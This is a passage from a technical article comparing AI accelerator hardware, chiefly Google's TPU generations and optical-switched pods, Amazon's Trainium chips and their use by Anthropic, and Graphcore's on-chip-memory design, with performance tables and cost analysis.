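| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | – | 16 | 700 | 256 | 1 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | – | 32 | 900 | 1,024 | 1.8 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | – | 32 | 1,200 | 4,096 | 4.9 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 459 | 96 | 2,765 | 8,960 | 5.2 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 4,614 | 192 | 7,300 | 9,216 | 29.3 |

Pod performance rose 3,600-fold because an Ironwood chip has 100 times the peak rate of a TPU v2 chip (4,614/46) and an Ironwood pod has 36 times as many chips as a v2 pod (9,216/256).

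The factor of 100 compares Ironwood's 8-bit arithmetic with the earlier chip's 16-bit arithmetic, which doubles the apparent gain. With BF16 on both chips, Ironwood is 50 times as fast, and its pod is 1,800 times as fast as the earlier pod. An Ironwood "chip" contains two compute chips in one package, so some of the remaining gain comes from using more silicon.

The pod's rated power grew 123-fold over the same period, so greater efficiency accounts for a factor of 29 in the total, or about 15 in BF16. Comparing chips at 8 bits also exaggerates the latest jump in efficiency. Ironwood performs 5.6 times as many operations per watt as TPU v5p at 8 bits but only 2.8 times as many at 16 bits, because Ironwood runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, while v5p ran both at the same speed.

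Memory bandwidth grew only about tenfold from TPU v2 to Ironwood, so Ironwood needs batches of about 316 vectors to reach its peak speed, nearly five times as many as TPU v2.

### Optical switches in TPU v4

For TPU v4, Google wanted a pod of 4,096 chips, four times as many as before. A two-dimensional torus of that size would have had too few links across its middle for work in which every chip has to send data to many others. Cutting a 64 × 64 torus in half severs 128 links, while cutting a three-dimensional 16 × 16 × 16 torus in half severs 512. The three-dimensional torus also shortens the longest route from 64 steps to 24.

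The three-dimensional design needs six links per chip. Some must cross the whole machine to close the rings, which is too far for copper, and optical links cost more than ten times as much as electrical ones, according to *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023).

Reliability was a bigger problem. Each CPU server controls four TPUs, so the pod has 1,024 servers, and a training job stops if any server it uses fails.

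Google dealt with both problems with optical circuit switches. Tiny movable mirrors in these switches direct light from any incoming fibre into any outgoing one, and can change the route within milliseconds. The switches don't decode the data they carry, so they use little power and don't limit the speed of the link.

Each rack holds a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 chips joined by copper cables. Each of the cube's six faces has 16 optical links, for a total of 96. To close a ring, links on opposite faces must go to the same switch, so the pod needs 48 switches. Each switch takes two fibres from each of the pod's 64 cubes, which fills 128 ports, and has eight more ports for tests and repairs. The mirrors in the switches determine which cubes are neighbours, so Google can replace a broken cube with any other cube in the pod without moving a cable.

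Optical switches greatly improve availability. Suppose each server works 99% of the time, servers fail independently, and Google wants to run jobs on 1,024 chips, which need 256 servers. In a fixed network, all the servers in a given block of 256 work at once only 0.99²⁵⁶, or 8%, of the time. With optical switches, the job can use any 16 working cubes. A cube has 16 servers, so it works 0.99¹⁶, or 85%, of the time. On average, 54 of the 64 cubes are usable, enough for three jobs that together fill 75% of the pod. The 2023 paper also gives 75% for this case and concludes that, without the switches, servers would have to work 99.9% of the time.

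Ironwood's odd pod size results from this approach. The pod's 9,216 chips form 144 cubes. Four jobs of 2,048 chips use 128 cubes and leave 16 spare.

The switches also made pods easier to schedule and build. On TPU v3, a job that needed 256 chips had to wait for 256 idle chips next to one another, but on TPU v4 it could use any four free cubes. Google could not use a TPU v3 pod until it had installed and tested all 1,024 chips and their cables, but it could use each TPU v4 rack as soon as that rack was ready.

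Users can choose the shape of their part of the pod to suit how they split the model. In one test on 512 chips, a search over shapes and ways of splitting the model found a setup that trained a language model 2.3 times as fast as a novice's setup did. A similar search improved an expert's setup for GPT-3 by a factor of 1.2. Users can also have the switches "twist" the torus, which shifts some of the wrap-around links to shorten the longest routes. In a one-day sample from November 2022, 28% of jobs used this option.

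The optical equipment accounted for less than 5% of the pod's cost and less than 3% of its power. Google compared the pod with a design that linked groups of eight TPUs through InfiniBand, a network common in GPU clusters, and estimated that this design would have needed 568 switches instead of 48. In a simulation, adding up gradients took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long over InfiniBand, but training as a whole might have slowed by as little as 10%, because communication takes up only part of the time. The main advantages of optical switching were therefore availability and flexibility, with a smaller gain in speed.

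Large training runs have used these pods efficiently. PaLM, Google's language model with 540 billion weights, sustained 57.8% of the hardware's peak rate over 50 days, roughly twice the utilisation of AlexNet's two gaming cards. Google reports goodput, the share of a system's normal training speed that remains after time lost to failures. It was 97% for Gemini 1.0 on TPU v4, and 93% for Gemini 2.5, which Google trained on several v5p pods in more than one data centre.

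Some faulty chips keep running but give wrong results, which can spoil a model without anyone noticing. To catch these faults, Ironwood repeats a random sample of its vector calculations on different circuits during idle moments and compares the answers. Jouppi and colleagues report that this check has found defective chips that every other test missed.

### Did the design go out of date?

A chip takes two to three years to design, build and deploy, and critics warned that a specialised one might be obsolete by the time it was deployed. Google's workload did change radically. The table shows what share of TPUs ran each type of network. Recurrent networks include the LSTMs that ran on the first TPU.

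| | July 2016 | April 2019 | February 2020 | October 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips counted | TPU v1 | TPU v3 | TPU v4 lite | TPU v4 | Training TPUs |
| Use | Inference | Both | Inference | Training | Internal work |
| Simple layered networks, including recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% | – |
| Recurrent networks | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% | under 0.5% |
| Convolutional networks | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% | – |
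| Transformers | – | 21% | 28% | 57% | 74% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because they cover different chips and mix inference with training. Recurrent networks, for example, fell from 29% of inference to 2% of training. But these differences cannot explain the rise of Transformers, which did not exist in 2016 and accounted for most of the work on Google's training TPUs six years later.

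TPU v2's design remained useful after this change mainly because Google had specialised it for matrix multiplication rather than for one kind of network. Transformers also use matrix multiplication, and the programmable vector unit could handle their other steps. Jouppi and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper that circuits built specifically for recurrent networks would have been of little use once those networks lost popularity.

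Google did take one such risk by adding small processors called SparseCores to every training TPU. They serve recommendation models, which rank advertisements and videos and look up words and other items in tables that can fill several terabytes. The lookups read small, scattered pieces of memory and involve little arithmetic, so a systolic array handles them poorly. SparseCores take up about 5% of the chip's area and power. When Google moved one recommendation model's tables to CPU memory, TPU v4 ran the model five to seven times more slowly.

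As Transformers became more common relative to recommendation models, Google found another use for the SparseCores. They now also help combine data from different chips while the main processors do arithmetic. SparseCores take up only about 5% of the chip, so little would have been wasted if Google had found no new use for them.

The compiler also made the hardware easier to change. A CPU has to run programs compiled years ago, but Google recompiles its models for each TPU, so its engineers could widen the instructions by more than half between TPU v2 and Ironwood to control additional units.

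The workload figures are weaker evidence of flexibility than they seem, because researchers also favour networks that suit the available hardware. Google does more than 90% of its training on TPUs, so an idea that runs badly on them is less likely to become a large part of its workload, an example of Hooker's hardware lottery. Transformers replaced recurrent networks partly because they process a whole text at once, as large matrix multiplications. They suit GPUs just as well as TPUs, and Google's researchers trained the first ones on Nvidia's P100. The TPU's history therefore shows that a matrix-multiplication chip can outlast several kinds of network, but not how well it would run a successful network that needed something else.

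The 2026 paper lists, in order of importance, six features of TPU v2 that later training chips from other companies adopted. The right-hand column gives the closest equivalent on Nvidia's GPUs.

| Feature of TPU v2 | Nvidia's equivalent |
|---|---|
| Systolic arrays | Tensor Cores, which are much smaller matrix circuits (2017) |
| Narrow number formats with a wide range | BF16 on the A100 (2020) |
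| HBM | P100 (2016) |
| Dedicated links between chips | NVLink on the P100 (2016) |
| On-chip memory that software controls through copying circuits | Software-controlled memory since the first CUDA GPUs; circuits that copy blocks of a matrix on the H100 (2022) |
| Vector units | The GPU's ordinary arithmetic units |

Nvidia's GPUs had several of these features before Google deployed TPU v2, so the list is better evidence that the two companies converged on similar designs than that others followed Google. Jouppi and colleagues know of no other company that has adopted SparseCores or optical circuit switches in its accelerators.

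### TPU v4 against Nvidia's A100

Google's engineers wrote both papers, so results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark with shared rules, are a useful check. Companies train the same models to the same accuracy and publish how long it took. Each company tunes its own software and chooses the size of its system.

The 2023 paper compares TPU v4 with the A100 using results from MLPerf Training 2.0, published in 2022. BERT is a Transformer that processes text, and ResNet is a convolutional network for images. The speeds are for systems of about 4,000 chips, but Google took its own power measurements on systems of 64 chips.

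| | A100 | TPU v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate in BF16 (trillion operations/s) | 312 | 275 |
| Chip area (mm²) | 826 | under 600 |
| Speed on BERT (A100 = 1) | 1 | 1.15 |
| Speed on ResNet (A100 = 1) | 1 | 1.67 |
| Power per chip on BERT (watts) | 380 | 197 |
| Power per chip on ResNet (watts) | 273 | 206 |

TPU v4 was faster than the A100 on both models despite its lower peak rate and smaller size. This was partly because, on BERT, Nvidia's software reduced the A100's clock to stay within the power limit, which lowered its peak from the advertised rate to about 283 trillion operations per second. If the power figures also hold for the larger systems, TPU v4 used less than half as much energy as the A100 to train either model.

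The paper suggests that data reuse partly explains the difference in power. TPU v4's arrays use each input 128 times, compared with four times in the A100's matrix circuits. The A100 also has about 100 times as much register memory, which it needs to keep its many threads ready.

The start-up Graphcore's IPU, which has a very different design, was less than a quarter as fast as TPU v4 on both models in systems of 256 chips.

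Like Google's comparison with the K80 six years earlier, this one appeared after Nvidia had announced a much faster chip, in this case the H100. Google replied that the A100 and TPU v4 both entered service in 2020 and used the same 7-nanometre process, and that the large clouds did not yet offer the H100 when Google did the research. That makes the A100 a fair comparison for judging the design, but the result doesn't carry over to later generations. TPU v5p, from 2023, has less than half the H100's peak rate at 16 bits.

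### Two chips, then four systems

In April 2026 Google announced separate eighth-generation chips for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i). Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that the company had anticipated the growth of inference several years earlier. Both chips can do either job, but each is more efficient at the one it was designed for.

The new pair differ in their memory, networks and helper processors. Google had already built TPU v4 lite for inference alongside TPU v4, although Tom's Hardware described the new pair as the first time Google had shipped two designs in one generation.

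In November, Google added two more systems based on the same chips. The figures for TPU 8i Max come from Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, which calculated them by doubling the figures for TPU 8i.

| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | TPU 8tx | TPU 8i Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Large-scale training | Inference | Confidential inference | Inference on very long inputs |
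| Chip | 8t | 8i | 8t | Two 8i chips in one package |
| Peak rate in FP4 (trillion operations/s) | 12,600 | 10,100 | – | 20,200 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 6.5 | 8.6 | – | 17.2 |
| On-chip memory (MB) | 128 | 384 | – | 768 |
| Network | 3D torus | Boardfly | Boardfly | – |

TPU 8t keeps the torus and the SparseCores and extends the pod to 9,600 chips. The pod's peak rate at 4 bits is 2.8 times that of an Ironwood pod at 8 bits. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) state in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that FP4 doubles the arrays' throughput, so with both pods at 8 bits the ratio would be about 1.4. TPU 8t's memory bandwidth is about 10% lower than Ironwood's.

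Google also advertises up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar for the eighth-generation chip. The new chip's peak FP4 rate is also 2.7 times Ironwood's peak FP8 rate, so much of this gain may depend on how well a model trains in 4 bits.

TPU 8i has a lower peak rate than TPU 8t but a third more bandwidth and three times the on-chip memory, because generating text one token at a time is limited mostly by how quickly data arrives. Google sized the on-chip memory to hold the intermediate results that a model stores for each conversation. If these take up 100 kilobytes per token, one chip's 384 megabytes can hold the results for about 3,800 tokens. A million-token conversation would need 100 gigabytes, the on-chip memory of about 260 chips. TPU 8i Max doubles the memory per package for such long inputs, which include large codebases (Dotson, 2026, *Google advances agentic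 AI custom silicon expanding TPU family*).

The inference chip also needed a different network. Many current models use a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, which may be on any chip in the pod. The messages are small, so the number of steps from chip to chip matters more than the bandwidth of each link. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, the longest route takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps.

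Google's new layout, Boardfly, reduces this to seven. Four chips form a ring on one board, eight boards connect directly to one another to form a group, and optical switches link as many as 36 groups. TPU 8i also replaces the SparseCores with a circuit that combines results from different processors. Google says this circuit cuts the delay on the chip by up to a factor of five.

TPU 8tx is for companies and governments with sensitive data. A processor normally has to decrypt data before working on it, which exposes the data to anyone who controls the machine. Dotson reports that TPU 8tx keeps both the data and the model's weights in a protected area of the hardware. Google built TPU 8tx by combining the training chip with AMD server processors and the Boardfly network.

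Google is also selling its training chip for inference, which suggests that the split between training and inference is about efficiency. The peak rates of TPU 8t and TPU 8i differ by only 20%, and both still use systolic arrays. Google is now specialising the parts around the arithmetic, such as memory, networks and host processors, which are cheaper to change than the chip itself. Tom's Hardware reports that this approach can deliver specialised systems in months instead of years. *Google unveils two new specialised AI chips to step up competition* (Kitson, 2026) describes the variants as a departure from Google's earlier two-year cycle.

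As Google has added TPU variants, it has also had to serve more customers. It built the first TPUs only for its own services, but *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports nearly 100 TPU customers.

Google's performance per chip is still well below Nvidia's. Rubin's peak rate for inference is about 2.5 times that of TPU 8i Max, and its memory bandwidth is about 1.3 times as high. Google can compensate by linking more chips or charging less for them, so these figures alone do not show which is the better purchase. Outside customers also could not test the new systems widely by mid-November 2026, when Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed all four as "coming soon". Kitson gives 2027 as the launch date for the two newest.

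Analysts disagree about whether customers will be able to use so many variants well. Futurum Group's *Google Splits Its TPU Line to Enter the Era of Agentic Silicon* warns that the added complexity may make TPUs harder to operate for anyone who does not work closely with a leading AI lab. SemiAnalysis expects the software for outside users to mature quickly because Google has decades of software engineering experience. Until now, Google could reuse most of its tuned software from one generation to the next because the design changed so little. The new generation has two networks and two kinds of helper processor, so the compiler has to hide more differences from the programmer.

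## Amazon's Trainium

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computers to other companies. Designing its own chips lets it avoid paying the profit margins of suppliers such as Intel and Nvidia, whereas Google built its first TPU to limit the cost of running its own services. Amazon's Trainium chips have much lower peak computing rates than Nvidia's GPUs from the same years, but Anthropic runs its Claude models on more than a million of them, according to Peake.

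### From Annapurna Labs to Trainium4

Annapurna Labs, an Israeli start-up founded in 2011, designed low-power chips for networks and servers. Amazon began working with it around 2013, according to IEEE ComSoc's *AWS to deploy AI inference chips from Cerebras in its data centers*, and bought it in 2015 for $350 million (Goldman, 2025). The team first worked on general cloud hardware. Its Nitro system took over two jobs that had used up CPU time, handling network traffic and dividing a server among customers. Its Graviton chips are CPUs that AWS rents out alongside Intel's.

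Amazon revealed its first AI chip, Inferentia, in November 2018 and offered it to customers a year later, according to The Next Platform's *How AWS Can Undercut Nvidia With Homegrown AI Compute Engines*. Like the first TPU, it handled only inference and used ordinary server memory. Trainium1, which Amazon announced in December 2020, added HBM so that it could also train models. Annapurna designs the Trainium chips with help from outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI.

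The table combines the figures in AWS's *Trainium2 Architecture* and AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* with the sizes of Amazon's servers.

| | Trainium1 | Trainium2 | Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 (announced) | 2024 | 2025 |
| Peak rate in BF16 (trillion operations/s) | 191 | 667 | 671 |
| Peak rate in FP8 (trillion operations/s) | 191 | 1,299 | 2,517 |
| HBM (GiB) | 32 | 96 | 144 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 0.8 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
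| Main on-chip memory (MiB) | 48 | 224 | 256 |
| Links to other chips (GB/s per chip) | 384 | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| Most chips in one linked group | 16 | 64 | 144 |

Trainium3 went on sale in December 2025, a year after Trainium2 (Jander, 2025, *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3*). It doubled Trainium2's 8-bit computing rate but left the BF16 rate almost unchanged, so developers who train in BF16 gain only more memory and faster links.

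Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027. Amazon expects it to have 10 times Trainium3's computing performance, 5 times its memory bandwidth and twice its memory capacity (EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026)). A year earlier, the targets were 6 times the performance and 4 times the bandwidth, according to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026). The same article reports that AI agents ran hundreds of experiments on the chip's power use in under a week, work that used to take months, and made one important circuit 30% more efficient.

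Five times Trainium3's bandwidth is 24.5 terabytes per second, slightly more than Nvidia's Rubin already offers. The tenfold gain in computing speed may depend partly on the number format. Trainium3 processes 4-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, so a chip that processed 4-bit numbers twice as fast would gain a factor of two from that alone.

### Inside the chip

Trainium1 has two processors, which Amazon calls NeuronCores, and the later chips have eight. AWS's *Trainium/Inferentia2 Architecture Guide for NKI* describes four engines in each core, which work at the same time on separate streams of instructions:

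- The tensor engine is a systolic array of 128 × 128 cells for matrix multiplication.
- The vector engine handles steps in which each output depends on several inputs, such as normalisation.
- The scalar engine applies a function to each number separately.
- The fourth engine consists of eight small processors that run ordinary C code, so programmers can add operations that the designers did not plan for.

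As on the TPU, software decides what to keep in on-chip memory. Take a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 neurons, and a batch of 512 input vectors. One Trainium1 core can compute it as follows:

1. Copying circuits bring blocks of weights and inputs from HBM into the core's main on-chip memory.
2. The tensor engine loads a tile of 128 × 128 weights into the array. The layer has 1,024 such tiles.
3. The 512 vectors pass through the tile, one per clock cycle. The next tile loads in the background, which can take as little as 32 cycles.
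4. A separate 2 MiB memory adds up the results of the 32 tiles that belong to the same neurons.
5. The scalar engine applies the nonlinear function and writes the outputs back to the main on-chip memory.

The multiplications take 1,024 × 512 cycles, or 0.19 milliseconds at 2.8 billion cycles per second. Each pass through a tile takes at least 64 cycles, so a single vector uses at most 1/64 of the array's capacity.

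Trainium3 keeps the 128 × 128 array, but each cell can multiply four pairs of 8-bit numbers per cycle, according to AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*. Its peak rate follows from the number of cells, the clock frequency and the eight cores:

**16,384 × 4 × 2 × 2.4 billion per second × 8 ≈ 2,517 trillion operations per second**

Trainium3 uses microscaling to avoid losing too much accuracy with so few bits. Each group of 32 numbers shares a scale factor. In one common FP8 format, the smallest positive number is about 0.002, so a group of values near 0.0005 would all round to zero. If the chip first divides them by a shared factor of 2⁻¹⁹, they become about 262, which FP8 can store with its usual precision. The scale factor takes 8 bits per group, or a quarter of a bit per number.

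Amazon has changed the network more than the array. Trainium1 servers join 16 chips in a 4 × 4 torus, and the larger Trainium2 servers join 64 in a 4 × 4 × 4 torus, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. For Trainium3, Amazon replaced the torus with switches that connect each chip to every other chip in a group of 64 or 144 (AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture*). The switched network suits mixture-of-experts models, for which Google also redesigned its inference network. Nvidia already used switches in its 72-GPU rack. Trainium4 will extend the group to as many as 1,152 chips.

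### Trainium2 against Nvidia's B200

Trainium2 and Nvidia's B200 both came out in 2024. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) compares their peak rates and bandwidth, using the version of the B200 in Nvidia's racks. The memory and power figures come from Tom's Hardware.

| | Trainium2 | B200 | B200 relative to Trainium2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak rate in 16 bits (trillion operations/s) | 667 | 2,500 | 3.7 times |
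| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2.9 | 8 | 2.8 times |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 96 | 192 | 2 times |
| Power (watts) | no figure | 1,200 | – |
| Operations per byte needed for peak rate | 230 | 313 | 1.4 times |

Without a power figure for Trainium2, the table cannot show which chip is more efficient. Trainium2 would have to draw at most 320 watts to match the B200 in peak operations per watt, and at most 435 watts to match it in bandwidth per watt.

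Trainium2 is worse than the B200 on every published measure, but its disadvantage is smallest in memory. It has 27% of the B200's peak rate and 36% of its memory bandwidth. If its total cost of ownership, which includes power, networking and buildings as well as the chip, were 30% of the B200's, a dollar spent on Trainium2 would buy 11% less peak computation than a dollar spent on the B200, but 21% more bandwidth. Trainium2 would then be cheaper for work limited by memory bandwidth, such as writing text one token at a time, while the B200 would be cheaper for work limited by arithmetic, such as training on large batches. Trainium2 would have to cost less than 27% as much as the B200 to be cheaper for both.

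Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Nvidia is well ahead in cost per unit of training computation, but that Trainium2 is highly competitive in cost per token and per unit of bandwidth. They argue that this suited Anthropic's emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the successful ones. Writing the attempts is inference, so much of this training depends on memory bandwidth.

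A buyer needs nearly three Trainium2 chips to match the memory bandwidth of one Nvidia B200, and so has to split a model across more chips, which makes the links between them more important. The largest linked group of Trainium2 chips has a combined memory bandwidth of 186 terabytes per second, compared with 576 for Nvidia's rack, so Nvidia's rack can generate each user's text faster if cost is not a constraint.

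Amazon previewed Trainium3SR in December 2026. In this system, an ordinary Trainium3 processes the prompt and a second Amazon chip generates the answer (EconoTimes, *AWS Previews Trainium3SR System*, 2026). The second chip relies on fast on-chip memory (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, 2026). Amazon says the system can generate up to 2,200 tokens per second with Ergo, Amazon's own model, which uses 55 billion weights per token. At one byte per weight and one pass per token, that would require reading 121 terabytes of weights per second, which equals the full HBM bandwidth of about 25 Trainium3 chips.

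### Anthropic and the other customers

Amazon's largest Trainium project is Rainier, a cluster for Anthropic spread over several data centres. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues identified three AWS campuses for Anthropic in the final stages of construction, with a combined capacity of more than 1.3 gigawatts. They expected the largest to hold just under a million Trainium2 chips. A million of these chips have about the same peak 8-bit performance as 660,000 of Nvidia's H100s. The buildings use the same air-cooled design as AWS's older data centres. Problems assembling the servers had slowed the start. The chip was still largely unproven when Anthropic committed to it.

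Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and added another $4 billion in November 2024, when Anthropic named AWS its main training partner. Anthropic's choice of Trainium is therefore weaker evidence of the chip's quality than a purchase by an independent company would be. But Anthropic also depends on the chip for its own business. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Anthropic serves customers from Trainium2 and Trainium3 and uses them to generate text during reinforcement learning. Anthropic has also become heavily involved in designing new Trainium chips.

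In 2025 Anthropic was the only large outside user, and its planned use exceeded Amazon's own. According to the headline of a March 2026 TechCrunch report that Peake cites, the chip has also won over OpenAI and Apple. Amazon plans to start selling Trainium3 in 2027 to companies for their own data centres, according to Xie and colleagues. Its chip business, which includes Graviton, has passed $25 billion in annualised revenue (Midland's *How Amazon became one of the world's top chip companies*).

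AWS still buys from Nvidia. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, said in December 2026 that AWS would deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs within two years (Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

The total number of Trainium chips is uncertain, and Epoch AI says it is least confident in its Trainium estimates. Nvidia has disclosed shipments of some of its chips, but for Amazon, Epoch AI has to rely on indirect evidence and a few analysts. The chips in large data centres such as Anthropic's give a minimum for the total.

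### The price advantage

Amazon claims that Trainium3 cuts the cost of training and inference by 50% compared with GPUs, according to Introl's *Amazon's Trainium3 throws down the gauntlet in the AI chip wars*. The saving depends on which GPU, model and price a customer would otherwise have chosen.

Amazon's claim can be partly checked against AgentX, a public SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays real sessions in which AI agents wrote code. The typical request has about 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output (Faisal's *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (2026)). In November 2026, Trainium3 led Nvidia's GB300, a rack of 72 B300 GPUs, by 4% and delivered up to 2.28 times as much performance per dollar (EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026)). These figures suggest that most of Trainium3's advantage is its lower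 cost. At best, a given amount of work costs 56% less on Trainium3, which is roughly in line with Amazon's claim.

*AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) also credits the design. In its tests, Trainium3 reached its peak memory bandwidth even with small transfers, which Nvidia's GPUs could not do. But Trainium3 took longer to produce the first token, probably because arithmetic speed limits how fast a chip can read a long prompt, and Trainium3's peak FP4 rate is only 28% of the B200's.

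Amazon submitted the benchmark results itself, and Annapurna's engineers helped SemiAnalysis check its tests of the hardware. The benchmark estimates what the hardware costs its owner, so it shows Amazon's potential saving better than a customer's, which depends on AWS's rental prices. Nvidia's Vera Rubin, also on sale by late 2026, beat Trainium3 on performance per dollar.

### Making the chips usable

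For years, software was a bigger obstacle to using Trainium than hardware. PyTorch users normally use eager mode, in which the chip executes each line as the program reaches it. This makes it easy to inspect intermediate results and find mistakes. Amazon's earlier software, built on an add-on called PyTorch/XLA, instead collected operations into a graph and compiled them before running anything. Users had to mark the points in the training loop where the chip should execute the graph. They also had to replace PyTorch's standard tools for splitting a model across chips with special ones. Chen and Patel write that converting research code this way was "a massive turnoff" for people who had tried it.

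These problems affected researchers most. A company that serves a finished model adapts its code once and then runs it for months, while researchers constantly try new designs and need every PyTorch function to work. This helps explain why Trainium succeeded first in inference, although it was named for training.

Amazon's new software, TorchNeuron, supports eager mode and PyTorch's standard tools. In principle, users only have to change the device name in their code from "cuda" to "neuron". Amazon hired the leader of Google's similar project for TPUs to work on it, and uses up to 80,000 processor cores for automated tests. SemiAnalysis's engineers tried it on Trainium3 for several weeks and liked it, but ran into bugs and judged it far less mature than CUDA.

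Developers who want the chip's full speed still have to write their own kernels in NKI, Amazon's kernel language. They cut each matrix into tiles that fit the array, arrange the data so that the numbers to be added together lie in different rows of on-chip memory, and decide which matrix stays in the array while the other moves through it. A poor choice forces the chip to swap rows and columns between steps, often using the same array that would otherwise be multiplying. The compiler coordinates the four engines for them.

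### Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA

Microsoft and Meta have produced far fewer chips than Amazon, and neither is among the five designers that Epoch AI tracks. Microsoft announced its first Maia chip in November 2023, five years after Inferentia, and its second, Maia 200, in January 2026. Meta introduced MTIA in 2023. Besides starting later than Amazon, neither company had a customer like Anthropic to take most of its early production. Microsoft's largest AI customer, OpenAI, had built its models on Nvidia's GPUs and needed capacity before Maia was ready. Meta initially designed MTIA for its recommendation models and bought GPUs to train its language models. Smaller orders also raise the cost of each chip, which makes it easier to buy more GPUs instead.

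## Graphcore, Groq and Cerebras

Microsoft and Meta can run their own services on the chips they design, but a start-up has to win every customer from Nvidia. Graphcore, Groq and Cerebras, part of the wave of start-ups that appeared around the time of the first TPU, tried to win them by keeping a model's weights on the processor instead of in HBM.

On-chip memory is fast because data travels only a short distance. It takes up more space than DRAM because each bit usually needs six transistors, rather than one transistor and a capacitor. The table compares the three designs with a GPU. For a single user, the ratio of memory bandwidth to model size limits how fast a model can generate text.

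| | Graphcore GC200 | Groq's first chip | Cerebras WSE-3 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory for weights (GB) | 0.94 (on chip) | 0.23 (on chip) | 44 (on wafer) | 192 (HBM) |
| Bandwidth (TB/s) | 47 | 80 | 21,000 | 8 |
| Time to read the whole memory (microseconds) | 20 | 3 | 2 | 24,000 |
| Units needed to hold 70 GB of weights | 75 | 305 | 2 | 1 |

### Graphcore and the model on the chip

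Graphcore, a British company founded in 2016, expected neural networks to keep changing. In *Scalable Silicon Compute* (2017), a set of conference slides, co-founder Simon Knowles argued that the best models changed every year, so a chip should not favour any particular structure. He also assumed that a model would fit into on-chip memory, and called the approach "model on chip".

Limited power was part of his case for so much memory. Graphcore roughly estimated that the largest chip a factory could make in 2017, if filled with arithmetic units, would perform 500 trillion operations per second but draw 500 watts, too much for a standard card. A chip with a quarter of that arithmetic would draw 125 watts and have room for 337 megabytes of memory. Graphcore could therefore use the space for memory, since it lacked the power to fill it with arithmetic units. Two such chips would offer 100 times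 the memory bandwidth of a GPU card that drew the same power, but only 4% of its memory capacity.

Graphcore called its processor the IPU, for intelligence processing unit. The first version had 1,216 small cores, each with 256 KiB of its own memory, according to Jia, Tillman and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting the Graphcore IPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking*. The cores work in repeated rounds:

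1. Each core computes with the data in its own memory.
2. Cores that finish early wait for the others.
3. The cores exchange results along routes that the compiler has planned, and the next round begins.

Each of the IPU's cores performed 64 operations per cycle at 1.6 billion cycles per second, giving the chip a peak of 124.5 trillion operations per second, almost exactly the same as Nvidia's V100. But the IPU's local memories delivered 45 terabytes per second in total, so it needed only 2.8 operations per byte to reach its peak, compared with 139 for the V100. Each core also ran its own program, so branches did not slow the chip as they do a GPU.

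Jia and colleagues at the investment firm Citadel tested matrix multiplication on a system that Graphcore had lent them. The IPU clearly beat the V100 in FP32, but neither chip clearly won with 16-bit inputs, which developers preferred for training. The IPU's strengths therefore lay in irregular programs and small batches, while most developers wanted large, regular multiplications.

The researchers judged the chip's 304 MiB of memory sufficient for many models of the time. To save memory, Graphcore recommended small batches, which leave fewer intermediate results to store, and recomputed some of these results during the backward pass instead of keeping them. In Graphcore's test on an image-recognition network, recomputing cut memory use to about a fifth and increased the arithmetic by about 25%.

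### Why growing models hurt Graphcore

Graphcore's second chip, the GC200 of 2020, had 1,472 cores and 897 MiB of memory, which took up half the chip. Common training methods need about 16 bytes per weight, so the chip could hold at most 59 million weights during training, even with no space set aside for intermediate results. AlexNet had 60 million weights in 2012, and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Training GPT-3 takes 2.8 terabytes for the weights, gradients and related values, which would fill about 3,000 GC200s or 35 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte A100s.

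Better manufacturing could not close a gap this large. Graphcore tripled its on-chip memory when it moved from a 16-nanometre to a 7-nanometre process, but its third chip, Bow, had no more memory than the second. *Space Efficient Sequence Alignment for SRAM-Based Computing* (2023) reports that Bow only ran faster, which raised its memory bandwidth from 46.9 to 65.2 terabytes per second. Jouppi and colleagues report that on-chip memory became denser more slowly than arithmetic circuits did, so Google's Ironwood has only four times as much main on-chip memory as its TPU v2, on a considerably larger area of silicon.

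Graphcore considered HBM too expensive. At a 2021 conference, Knowles said that 40 gigabytes of it would triple the cost of a processor (Cutress, 2021, *Hot Chips 2021 Live Blog*). Graphcore instead put four chips in a machine with 512 gigabytes of ordinary DDR4 server memory and streamed the weights of large models from there.

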